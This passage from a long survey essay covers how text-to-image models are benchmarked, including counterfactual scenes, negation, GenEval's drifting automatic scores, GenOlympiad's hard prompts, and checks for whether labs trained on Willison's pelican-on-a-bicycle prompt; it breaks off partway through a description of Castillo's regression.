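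To check the judges, two people marked 1,000 pictures. Lei and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The two people's agreement with each other was 0.85. The judges were less reliable on altered scenes than on ordinary ones, though Gemini's agreement with the two people fell clearly only when the result was stated. It was 0.71 on ordinary scenes, 0.58 on altered scenes with the result stated, and 0.70 on altered scenes with the result left to infer. Qwen's was 0.77 on ordinary scenes and 0.70 on both kinds of altered scene. Gemini agreed with people much more on pictures from Nano Banana Pro (0.84) than on those from FLUX.2-dev (0.58).

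Gemini-3-Pro drafted the scenarios, wrote the questions and scored the pictures, including those by Nano Banana Pro, a model from its own company. When the result was stated, Gemini-3-Pro gave Nano Banana Pro 0.76, while Qwen gave it 0.67, almost level with GPT-Image-1.5 at 0.66. The two judges still agreed closely on the overall ranking of the 14 models.

The drop in score from stated to inferred results is easier to interpret, because the correct picture, the judges' instructions and the rule about zeros are the same for both. Nano Banana Pro lost 0.09 and GPT-Image-1.5 lost 0.18. These losses are a fair estimate of how much each model's score falls when it has to work out the result for itself.

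### Rarity without reasoning

Lei and colleagues ran follow-up tests on the ten open models to find the source of their failures. In one test, they took 113 rare pairs of things from an earlier dataset and made a common counterpart for each. None of the pairs involved a changed law or required deduction. The models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on rare ones.

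Each model lost between 0.07 and 0.15 because of the rare pairing. With the same judge, Qwen, the same models lost between 0.39 and 0.51 when CF-World altered a law and stated the result. The two tests use different scenes and questions, so the losses aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. Rare pairings seem to lower scores only modestly, and most of the loss in CF-World probably comes from something else.

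Another test replaced the names of key objects or properties in the stated result with descriptions, to see whether familiar nouns push models towards the usual appearance of things. Every model improved, but only by 0.01 to 0.09, with FLUX.2-dev gaining the most. Familiar nouns are therefore a small part of the problem at best, and some of the gain may come from the extra detail in the descriptions.

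A third test reduced the scenes to simple symbols governed by rules, such as gravity pointing left or up. The open models did poorly even under the ordinary rules, scoring from 0.19 to 0.61. Changing the rules lowered their scores by 0 to 0.12. FLUX.2-dev went from 0.53 to 0.52, and Qwen-Image stayed at 0.40. Their apparent inability to depict a world with different rules is therefore partly a difficulty with drawing the effects of any stated rule, including a true one.

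### The same picture in different words

A more tightly matched experiment uses pairs of prompts that describe the same picture in different ways. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, wrote 1,200 such pairs. For example, one prompt might place a ball to the right of a rabbit as the viewer sees it, and the other might place the ball on the rabbit's own left. If the rabbit faces the viewer, its left is on the right side of the picture, so both prompts describe the same layout. The second requires a small piece of reasoning, even when the scene is ordinary.

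A picture passed only if every object was in the right place and the reference object, here the rabbit, faced the right way. All 22 models did worse with the second kind of prompt. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, which did best with directions given from the viewer's point of view, fell from 68.2 to 38.2 per cent. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 fell from 64.1 to 44.3 per cent, the best score on the second kind of prompt.

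A further comparison makes it unlikely that the second wording is harder just because it is less usual. When the object's own left was also the left side of the picture, the change of wording lowered accuracy by only about 5 points, from 66.0 to 60.6 per cent averaged over all models. When left and right were reversed, accuracy fell from 68.5 to 18.8 per cent. In about three quarters of the reversed cases where the checking software could find all the objects, the model had used the viewer's left and right instead. So the models could draw these layouts and handle this kind of sentence, but they usually failed to reverse the directions.

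This result makes it harder to explain the CF-World scores purely by rarity, since requiring reasoning can by itself lower scores a great deal. On prompts that chained two such reasoning steps, GPT-Image-2 dropped from 56.1 to 12.8 per cent. The automatic marking agreed with people on 87 per cent of judgements, which is good enough for differences of this size.

In principle, a chat model could do the reasoning before the image model draws. Gu and colleagues tried this on 120 of the harder prompts with three image models. Rewriting the prompts alone raised average accuracy from 25.0 to 28.0 per cent, and checking the resulting pictures raised it to 29.2. They used a fairly small language model, Qwen3.6-27B, and a stronger one might do more. OpenAI's newer image models, versions 2.5 and 2.6, came out after the study.

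*TAILOR* (Li, Hong et al., 2026) varies rarity and reasoning in the same experiment. It pairs each of 80 tasks with its usual tool, two odd tools that would work, such as a coin for turning a screw, and two that could not. For each pairing, one prompt states the outcome and another leaves the model to predict it. The most useful case here is the odd tool that works, with the outcome stated, because the scene is rare but breaks no physical law and requires no prediction.

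Performance was worse with odd tools than with usual ones, and worse still with impossible ones. Image models including GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana 2 tended to default to familiar scenes even when the prompt described the outcome. This supports the view that rarity itself makes a scene harder to depict, apart from the difficulty of inferring the outcome. The results for impossible tools are weaker evidence because failure is hard to show in a still picture, where a sponge that has failed to drive in a nail looks much like a sponge left beside one.

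Video models have a similar tendency. *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (2026) includes prompts whose sound and picture should contradict each other. When a prompt called for the sound of a splash on a dry floor, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 changed the scene so that the splash made physical sense, and the video therefore didn't match the prompt.

### Things that should stay out of the picture

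By late 2026, the leading models had largely overcome one of DALL-E 2's grammatical failures, its mishandling of negation. When Leivada and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for a tall woman without a handbag, all four pictures included a handbag. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on prompts of this type, such as a bathroom with "no horse anywhere in the scene". Three commercial systems, GPT-Image-1.5, Nano Banana and Ideogram v3, drew the forbidden thing in at most 12 per cent of images. The five open models did so in 34 to 64 per cent.

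Besides negation, the study's 698 prompts mention other things that shouldn't appear, including things that somebody merely imagines, comparisons such as "as fierce as a tiger", and things out of sight. In one prompt, a man holds a whiteboard against his chest with a message on the hidden side. Every system showed the imagined or hidden things wrongly in about half of the images or more. For comparisons, error rates ranged from 32 to 62 per cent, though many of these errors were mild, such as a tiger on a team banner, which some people would accept.

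To check that the unwanted things weren't there by coincidence, Huang and colleagues replaced the words for them with blanks and generated the pictures again. The unwanted things then appeared in at most 9 per cent of images, so mentioning them had caused them to appear.

The researchers wrote the prompts about imagined, compared and hidden things by hand, and kept a prompt only if Gemini got at least one of three pictures wrong. This makes the set harder than ordinary use, and particularly unfair to Google's Nano Banana, which failed on 95 per cent of the images with hidden things. A separate set of 397 prompts from real users avoids that bias. Averaged over all eight systems, the error rates there were 51 per cent for imagined things, 28 per cent for comparisons and 80 per cent for hidden things. For negation the rate was 60 per cent, well above the rates on the simple made-up prompts,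 so success with "no horse" doesn't reliably carry over to the prompts people write.

Except for hidden things, rewriting the prompt helped more with these mistakes than with left and right. With the five open models, Ideogram's rewriting tool nearly always kept the hidden thing in the prompt, and about 79 per cent of those images were still wrong. For negation, imagined things and comparisons, the tool eliminated 58 per cent of the errors, mainly by deleting the troublesome word. If it removes the tiger from "as fierce as a tiger", for example, the image model can draw the right picture without having learned what "as fierce as" means.

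## Large benchmarks and their changing scores

Conwell and Ullman needed 169 people to mark 1,350 pictures from one model. Recruiting a panel for each of dozens of models is impractical, so most large benchmarks use software to mark the pictures. That makes testing cheap, but every score then depends on the marking software as well as the model being tested.

### How GenEval marks a picture

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) became one of the most popular tests of this kind. A program made its 553 short prompts by filling templates with random objects, colours, numbers and positions, so many are improbable, such as a toothbrush below a pizza. The six tasks are to draw one object, two different objects, two to four of the same object, an object in a given colour, two objects in a given position and, as a test of binding, two objects in different colours.

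For a prompt such as "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave", the marking works like this:

1. An object detector, a model that locates things in pictures, puts a box around each thing it recognises and traces its outline. If it doesn't find both a bus and a microwave, the picture fails.
2. The software cuts out the bus and fills everything outside its outline with grey. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, compares the result with "a photo of a green bus", "a photo of a red bus" and so on. The best match decides the colour.
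3. The software does the same for the microwave, and the picture passes only if both colours are right.

The software checks numbers by counting the boxes and positions by comparing the centres of two boxes. Each model draws four pictures per prompt, and its score is the average of its pass rates on the six tasks.

Ghosh and colleagues checked the method by having people describe 1,200 pictures. The software agreed with people 83 per cent of the time, and people agreed with each other 88 per cent of the time. When all five raters agreed on a picture, the software matched them 91 per cent of the time.

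The best model in 2023, IF-XL, scored 0.61. It nearly always drew a single object correctly but scored only 0.35 on two colours and 0.13 on position. Alexander had guessed that either better language understanding or greater size would fix such failures. Among three sizes of the IF model with the same text encoder, scores on two colours rose with size (0.14, 0.17 and 0.35), but scores on position did not (0.10, 0.15 and 0.13). Stable Diffusion gained almost nothing from longer training between versions 1.2 and 1.5, then rose from 0.43 to 0.51 in version 2.0, which had a new text encoder. Both guesses were therefore partly right, though the versions of Stable Diffusion also differed in other ways.

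Ghosh and colleagues also searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for existing pictures that fitted the prompts. These scored 0.03 on position and 0.00 on two colours. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.17 on two colours, so it was probably combining things in ways its training pictures rarely showed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the search relied on CLIP, which may have missed suitable pictures.

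### From 0.61 to 0.94

Scores rose quickly after 2023. The figures below come from *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), which also introduces the adapted Qwen-Image shown in the last row. GPT-Image-1 is the version offered to developers of the GPT-4o generator that won Alexander's bet.

| Model | Counting | Position | Two colours | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
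| IF-XL | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-Image, with rewritten prompts | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Adapted Qwen-Image | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Position improved most, from about one picture in eight correct to nine in ten. Drawing a horse riding an astronaut depends partly on putting one thing above another, so this is real progress on the old complaint, unless developers achieved it by training on prompts in the benchmark's style. Rewriting the prompts raised Qwen-Image's position score from 0.76 to 0.87 without changing the image model.

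### When the judge falls behind

In December 2025, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, reported that the old scores had become badly wrong. They gave the 553 prompts to eight models released over about three years and showed every picture to three people. Including a second round with rewritten prompts, they collected 23,226 judgements. These are the percentages of correct pictures for seven of the models, using the original prompts:

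| Model | According to GenEval's software | According to people |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Nano Banana | 75.4 | 93.1 |

For the two oldest models, the software's scores were within about three points of people's, but for Nano Banana its score was 17.7 points too low. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, a growing gap between automatic scores and human judgement as the tested models become too advanced for the software to score accurately. Researchers often report gains of two or three points on GenEval, far less than this error. The software also ranked BAGEL above Nano Banana, although people rated Nano Banana more than five points higher for accuracy. With rewritten prompts, people scored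 Nano Banana at 96.7 per cent, which leaves the test almost no room to measure further progress.

The detector had been trained on COCO, a collection of labelled everyday photographs, and it recognised things best in their usual surroundings. When BAGEL correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. Kamath and colleagues suggest that this is because toothbrushes in COCO appear in bathrooms and hands, while birds appear in the sky. The detector was therefore prone to the mistake that the benchmark was meant to detect in image models, which is replacing an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one.

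The size of the error depends partly on whom the researchers asked and how. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 57 per cent with the people in the 2023 study but 42.5 per cent with the newer panel. In the 2023 study, IF-XL scored 72 per cent with people but only 61 per cent with the software, so the software may have scored some models too low from the start. But the newer study asked its panel the same questions about all eight models, so differences between panels can't explain why the gap widened.

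An audit of rejected pictures supports this. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) presents a system that draws a picture, checks it against a list of the prompt's requirements, and edits or redraws it if something is missing. GenEval's software rejected 227 of the system's 2,212 pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reviewed those 227 and judged 190 correct, including all 19 that should have shown only one or two plain objects. If GPT-5.5 was right, and all the accepted pictures deserved to pass, the system's real success rate was about 98 per cent. However, nobody rechecked the accepted pictures, and the auditor was another AI model.

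Researchers know about the problem with GenEval but still use it. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open image model, gives GenEval scores only for "historical continuity" and recommends reconsidering the benchmark. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (November 2026) still used it, with an object detector scoring the images.

### A question for each element

The replacement, GenEval 2, has 800 prompts with between three and ten elements each, 100 of each length. An element is an object, a property, a number or a relation. For example, "Two metal toys" has three elements, and "Seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten. Half of the benchmark's 40 objects are not on COCO's list.

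The marking method, Soft-TIFA, puts a separate question about each element to a model that can answer questions about pictures, by default Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. It records the probability pᵢ that this model gives to the correct answer, then averages the probabilities in two ways:

average for elements = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

average for the whole prompt = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

Kamath and colleagues give the example of a picture Flux.1-dev made for the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The judge gave probabilities of about 0.99 to the white colour, the plastic, the bicycles, the cows and their arrangement, but almost zero to the counts of four and three. The first average is 0.71, because five of the seven elements are present. The second is 0.01, because it multiplies the probabilities together and two of them are near zero.

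The team compared methods by measuring how often each gave a correct picture a higher score than an incorrect one. Soft-TIFA's second average did so 94.5 per cent of the time, and VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt, did so 92.4 per cent of the time. In tests with judges released at different times, VQAScore became less accurate on image models newer than its judge, while Soft-TIFA lost much less accuracy. A question about the colour of a bicycle is presumably easy to answer even if the rest of the scene is strange. Relations are harder to judge, and Soft-TIFA gave the verbs an average score of 31.4 when people accepted 65.0 per cent of them.

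The second average differs from the percentage of correct pictures, although papers sometimes use it to estimate that percentage. If nine of a picture's ten elements are certainly right and the tenth has a probability of only 0.01 of being right, the picture still scores 0.63, the tenth root of 0.01. Nano Banana scored 44.6 on this measure, but people judged only 31.0 per cent of its pictures completely right.

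### Small errors in long prompts

People's marks on GenEval 2 show a large gap between elements and whole prompts. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts got 85.3 per cent of the elements right but only 35.8 per cent of the prompts, the best result of any model in the study. Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If a model gets each element right with probability a, and the elements are independent, it gets all k of them right with probability aᵏ. For a prompt with ten elements:

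| Chance that one element is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

An apparently small improvement on single elements, from 90 to 99 per cent, raises a model's success rate on long prompts from about a third to nine tenths. With a single-element accuracy a of 0.853, averaging aᵏ over GenEval 2's prompt lengths k gives 38 per cent, close to Qwen-Image's actual 35.8.

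The formula works less well for Nano Banana on the longest prompts. It got 84.4 per cent of the elements right with the original wording, which leads to these predictions:

| Elements in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted percentage right | 60 | 51 | 43 | 36 | 31 | 26 | 22 | 18 |
| Actual percentage right | 58 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 18 | 20 | 12 | 4 |

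The match is good up to six elements, but after that the model did worse than predicted every time. Each figure is based on only about 50 pictures, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Long prompts contain more relations, which are difficult, but multiplying Nano Banana's average success rates for the kinds of element in the flamingo prompt gives 22 per cent, far above the 4 per cent it achieved on prompts of that length.

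This is relevant to Alexander's overloaded fox prompt. Independent errors can explain most of the decline on long prompts, but the extra decline beyond six elements suggests that each element also becomes harder to draw in a crowded scene. The cause could be limited working memory, as Alexander proposed, or a lack of space to draw everything clearly.

Mun and colleagues tried to overcome accumulating errors by using more computation on each prompt. Their image model, FLUX.2-Klein-9B, scored 34.2 on GenEval 2 by Soft-TIFA's stricter average. When it drew 32 pictures per prompt and another model chose the best, the score rose only to 41.6, though the same procedure reached 96.4 on the old GenEval. Choosing the best picture raised the score from 63 to 76 on prompts with three elements but left it at about 17 on prompts with ten. Their own system, which identifies what is wrong with a picture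 and corrects it, reached 71.5 overall and 48 on prompts with ten elements, using about 14 pictures per prompt. So a model that fails on its first attempt can often produce the right picture when given the right feedback, and choosing from a large batch works much less well when the chooser can't reliably recognise the right picture.

### The 801 hard prompts of GenOlympiad

By 2026, researchers had built several much harder benchmarks to stay ahead of the models. For *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) looked for prompts that the best models fail. They gave Claude Opus 5 their own examples as a guide and had it suggest about 1,600 tasks, then removed the weak and easy ones, leaving 801. To filter the tasks, they tested five image models and kept a task only if at least two models earned some marks, no more than two got full marks, and the average was low.

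The prompts are long, with a median of 169 words, and for most of them success depends on a few exact conditions. One requires 23 dice that add up to 131. Another gives the results of a small football league and requires a picture of the bottom team's captain celebrating while the top team's substitutes sit with their heads in their hands. The prompt doesn't name either team, so the model has to work out the table and then draw the opposite of what usually happens. According to Hu and colleagues, models tend to draw the winners celebrating.

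Scoring starts with easy questions, such as whether there are many dice in the picture. If any answer is no, the picture gets zero. For most of the hard questions, software first highlights the evidence on the picture. To count dice, it draws a box around each one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash confirms the boxes and reads the numbers. An ordinary program then counts the boxes and adds the numbers. Strict scoring gives credit only if the picture meets every hard condition, while relaxed scoring gives partial credit.

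On 117 questions that needed marked evidence, the judge agreed with people 68.4 per cent of the time when it looked at the plain picture and 91.5 per cent when it saw the boxes and lines. If the software can't locate the evidence, the task doesn't count towards that model's score. Weaker models had more tasks excluded, which probably raises their scores, since a picture with unrecognisable objects is rarely correct.

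These are the strict scores, in per cent, for some of the image models:

| Model | Strict score |
|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana | 5.5 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 2.2 |

OpenAI's score nearly tripled over four releases, from 5.2 for GPT-Image-1 to 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5. A second run of GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.2, so the total is stable, though its scores for single abilities moved by up to seven points. GPT-Image-1.5, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 were among the five models used to select difficult tasks, so the benchmark probably contains more tasks that those models fail. GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2.5 were not used in the selection, so the overall rise is more trustworthy than the changes between successive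 releases. The selection may also make Nano Banana Pro's lead over Nano Banana 2 somewhat too large.

### Language or drawing

Hu and colleagues also ran tests with language models, which can help show where the difficulty lies. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 drew the pictures. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol drew the pictures itself by writing web page code, without an image model. The table gives strict scores for all nine abilities.

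| Ability | GPT-Image-2.5 alone | GPT-Image-2.5 with rewritten prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol drawing with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated results of a computation | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Accurate text | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Scenes contrary to common sense | 23.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Consistency across a picture | 9.8 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Physical laws | 8.1 | 25.0 | 27.7 |
| Symbols, such as music or circuits | 20.5 | 30.4 | 42.3 |
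| Exact quantities | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| Knowledge of the world | 6.8 | 17.8 | 26.0 |
| Space and perspective | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
| **Overall** | **14.9** | **33.0** | **37.5** |

Rewriting more than doubled the overall score with the same image model. The largest gain was in computation, where GPT-Image-2.5 could evidently draw many of the pictures once GPT-5.6 Sol had worked out what they should contain. The researchers had told Claude to avoid tasks that a language model could simplify this way, so rewriting might help more on a less selective set. A weaker rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, brought the score only to 15.1, which may explain why Gu and colleagues gained so little from rewriting with a fairly small language model.

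In the first five rows, GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well whether it instructed an image model or wrote code. GPT-Image-2.5's main obstacle in these abilities seems to have been deciding what to draw. Code did clearly better on symbols, quantities and space. A program can place exactly 37 sweets with a simple loop or calculate a line of perspective, so the image model's drawing was probably an obstacle here too. Code also did better on knowledge of the world, but in that test GPT-5.6 Sol could search the web.

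Rewriting the descriptions to be more explicit did not help with space and perspective. The score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, though the drop may be mostly chance, since each ability has only about 90 tasks.

The newer GPT-6 Astra, also drawing with code, scored 40.5, the highest in the study. It was still wrong on most tasks, so replacing the image model with exact drawing tools doesn't remove the difficulty. Writing code for a picture requires its own kind of spatial planning. GPT-6 Astra's pictures also looked worse than GPT-Image-2.5's, with GPT-4.1 rating their appearance at 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.51.

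Alexander first guessed in 2022 that better language would solve most of the problem. That guess holds up fairly well here, although the language model that helped was far more than slightly better. The obstacle also differs between requests. CF-World stated the result in some prompts to separate inferring it from drawing it, and GenOlympiad's rewriting test does something similar on a wider range of tasks.

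### Why hard prompts give no everyday failure rate

Hu and colleagues say that their scores do not represent performance on easy prompts, so GPT-Image-2.5's strict score of 14.9 does not mean that it gets 85 per cent of ordinary requests wrong. Suppose a model draws 98 of every 100 requests correctly. If a tester goes through 40,000 requests and keeps only the 800 failures as a test, the same model will score close to zero on it.

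GPT-Image-1's generator drew all five scenes in Alexander's bet correctly, and the model scored 0.84 on GenEval but 5.2 per cent on GenOlympiad. GPT-Image-2 got 10.2 per cent on GenOlympiad but 74.6 per cent under strict marking on GenExam, which uses questions from school and university subjects. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional raters gave GPT-Image-2 an average of 8.96 out of 10 for how well its pictures matched 1,000 prompts. That figure is an average rating rather than a success rate, but it shows how good the model can look when the prompts haven't been selected for difficulty.

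The selection also limits what we can learn about improbability from the scores for the nine abilities. GPT-Image-2.5 did better on scenes contrary to common sense than on anything except text, so such scenes were not its main weakness within the test. But the filter removed easy tasks from every category. If most of the strange scenes Claude suggested were easy, the filter would have removed them before scores were calculated.

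Measuring the everyday failure rate would require a random sample of real requests, with people or a reliable judge checking each result. At OpenAI's 4 billion images a week, even a 1 per cent failure rate would mean 40 million wrong pictures each week.

### What preference votes measure

Arena's rankings reflect everyday use more closely, because visitors write their own prompts. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes preference votes as the usual gold standard for comparing models overall, but warns that the mix of prompts can hide systematic weaknesses. For example, if one prompt in twenty is improbable, a model that loses every vote on those prompts but wins 55 per cent of votes on the rest still wins about 52 per cent overall and ranks above its rival.

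Votes also mix taste with accuracy. HPDv2 is a large collection of human preferences that developers use to train scoring models. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), its annotators were instructed to consider both image quality and the match to the prompt, but to give quality precedence. A scoring model trained on such choices may learn the same priority.

Disagreement with votes therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark is wrong. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) criticises GenEval partly because its rankings can differ from human preference rankings. But the rankings might differ only because people reward beauty, which GenEval doesn't measure. The evidence from Kamath and colleagues is stronger, because they asked separately whether a picture matched its prompt and whether it was well made.

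Even so, models that do well in votes often do well under strict scoring too. Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation between GenOlympiad scores and the rankings on three voting sites. This is unsurprising, since a company with more data, computing power and skill will tend to improve both the look and the accuracy of its pictures. Nano Banana Pro was the exception, coming first among the image models on GenOlympiad but only around the middle in the votes.

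Mun and colleagues showed 25 volunteers pairs of pictures for 200 varied prompts from DrawBench, a set that Google had published with Imagen, and asked them to choose the picture that better matched the prompt. Counting ties as half, EPIC's pictures won 54.1 per cent of the comparisons with the same image model's first attempts, a lead that was not statistically significant. An automatic score that checks each requirement separately rose from 65 for those first attempts to 78 for EPIC's pictures. The volunteers may have missed small errors that the software detected, or the automatic score may have overstated the improvement. With 600 ratings for this comparison, the study was also too small to rule out a modest real preference for EPIC's pictures.

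## Checking whether models were trained on the famous prompts

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test prompts or close copies of them. This is especially likely with famous prompts, because people post them across the web with pictures and arguments. Developers may also read about a failure and fix it on purpose. Marcus raised this objection to the bet, whose five prompts had been public for three years when GPT-4o drew them.

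Publishing a prompt doesn't necessarily help a model draw it. A model needs a good picture of a horse riding an astronaut to learn from a web page how to draw one, and for years many of the pictures posted with that prompt were failures. Deliberate training on the prompt is the bigger worry, since developers can choose good examples and repeat them until the model succeeds.

### Three explanations for a better picture

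When a new model succeeds on a famous prompt that an older one failed, the developers may have trained it on that exact prompt or on many prompts of the same type, or the model may have become better at following descriptions in general. The picture could look the same in all three cases, but the explanations predict different results on similar and unrelated prompts. If the famous prompt is a horse riding an astronaut, a similar one would be a cow riding a firefighter, and an unrelated one would be a clock showing 6:50.

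| Explanation | Famous prompt | Close relatives | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the exact prompt | much better | little or no better | no better |
| Practice on the type | better | better | little or no better, perhaps worse |
| Higher general ability | better | better | better |

A simple calculation can separate the first row from the others. If F₁ and F₂ are the old and new models' success rates on the famous prompt, and R₁ and R₂ are their rates on close relatives, then

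excess improvement = (F₂ − F₁) − (R₂ − R₁).

If the success rate on the famous prompt rose from 10 to 90 per cent while the rate on similar prompts rose from 10 to 40, the famous prompt would have gained 50 points more, and training on that exact prompt would be the obvious explanation. A difference near zero would be evidence against that explanation, but it could result from either training on prompts of that type or a general improvement in ability. Distinguishing between those two requires testing unrelated prompts. The similar prompts also need to start at about the same success rate as the famous one, because a rate that is already 90 per cent can rise by at most 10 points.

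### Willison's pelican

The best-known prompt that models are suspected of having been trained on is "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle", which Willison has been giving to new language models since October 2024. SVG is a format that describes a picture in code, as a list of shapes with their positions, sizes and colours. A wheel might be a circle of radius 40 centred 100 units from the left and 200 from the top. The model writes this code as text, and another program turns it into a picture. To get the picture right, the model has to choose coordinates that make the frame meet both wheels and the pelican's feet reach the pedals.

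Willison meant the test partly as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models. In his 2025 talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, he counted 30 significant model releases in six months and said he was increasingly dissatisfied with the usual scores and leaderboards. Anyone can look at a model's drawing of a pelican and form an opinion. To his surprise, the models that drew better pelicans also tended to be more useful.

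On 20 May 2025 a pelican appeared briefly in the keynote of Google I/O, the company's developer conference. Willison traced it to Alexander Chen, who had written the code for the animation with help from Google's Gemini. The same day, Willison was calling the pelican his personal benchmark, "as seen in the Google I/O keynote". Its appearance suggests that people at Google had heard of the test, but it isn't evidence that the company trained Gemini on the test.

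Readers kept asking Willison how he knew that companies weren't training their models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) answered that they would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would try it on other creatures and vehicles, and much worse results there would reveal the cheating. He added that his real plan was to trick several companies into spending vast sums on cheating until one of them gave him a great pelican. He also quoted a denial from Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, "we do not hill climb on svg art", meaning that OpenAI doesn't tune its models step by step to improve such drawings.

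Willison also argued at the time that any such training was clearly going badly, because even the best models' pelicans still looked "laughably awful". That argument no longer holds. In October 2026, in his *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* posts, he praised drawings by Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Terra that had correctly shaped frames and a foot on the pedal on each side. Kimi K3.1 Pro also drew a good bicycle, but put both legs on the same side of the frame.

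Copying Willison's own gallery would not have produced these pictures, since most of the pelicans in it are bad. The programmer Steve Cosman has tried to make the pelican pictures available online even worse with a collection of supposed pelicans on bicycles, in which the first picture is a bear on a snowboard. Willison's *155 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”* (2026) links to the collection.

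### Spot checks with other animals

The first model to draw a really good pelican was probably Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Google's Jeff Dean posted a video of the pelican alongside a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle on a skateboard and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine. If these results were typical, the model had learned more than the pelican. But Google chose the examples, and every one is an animal with a vehicle, so they would look much the same if Google had trained the model on that type of drawing. Google advertised the model's better SVG animation, and Willison later wrote that Google was the only company he knew of whose staff had worked on SVG specifically.

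In April, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus* (2026) reported that a 21-gigabyte version of one of Alibaba's models had beaten Anthropic's new flagship, which got the bicycle frame wrong twice. Willison suspected that Alibaba might have trained on the pelican prompt, so he used up one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo riding a unicycle. He preferred Qwen's drawing again, partly because the flamingo wore sunglasses. He concluded that Alibaba wasn't cheating, but that a better pelican no longer indicated a more useful model, since he very much doubted that the small model was more capable than Anthropic's.

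A flamingo on a unicycle is very similar to a pelican on a bicycle, so the check could catch only the crudest cheating. Topfi, a user of the forum Hacker News, tried a slightly less similar prompt, a sloth on a skateboard, but the same Qwen model's drawing was barely recognisable. Topfi had seen the same pattern in Grok 4 Fast, which drew fairly consistent pelicans but a very poor mushroom in a rowboat.

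These examples are also weak evidence, because a sloth may be harder to draw than a pelican. A fair test has to measure how hard each combination is, which requires several models to draw all the same combinations.

### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

*Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) describes such a test, run in July 2026 for about $80. Castillo combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to get 48 prompts, worded almost exactly like Willison's. Each of seven models drew every combination three times, producing 1,008 drawings. Four were from American companies (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max).

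Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored each drawing from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and how well the action made sense. Castillo averaged the three scores.

The pelican came sixth of the eight animals. Bicycles came fifth of the six vehicles, almost level with planes. Planes did badly partly because some models took "plane" to mean a flat surface and stood the animal on it. The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of the 48 combinations. If companies had put real effort into this one drawing, it would probably have ranked higher.

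A low rank doesn't clear them, though, because the drawing might have come last without the training. A bicycle has many parts that have to connect, and the judge found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycle pictures. Castillo therefore used a regression, a statistical method that splits each score into several contributions:

score = m + d + p + b + c + chance.

Here m is the model's general level and d is the difficulty of the combination, estimated from all seven models. The other three terms measure whether a model does better than the others on pelicans (p), on bicycles (b), and on a pelican on a bicycle beyond what p and b explain (c).

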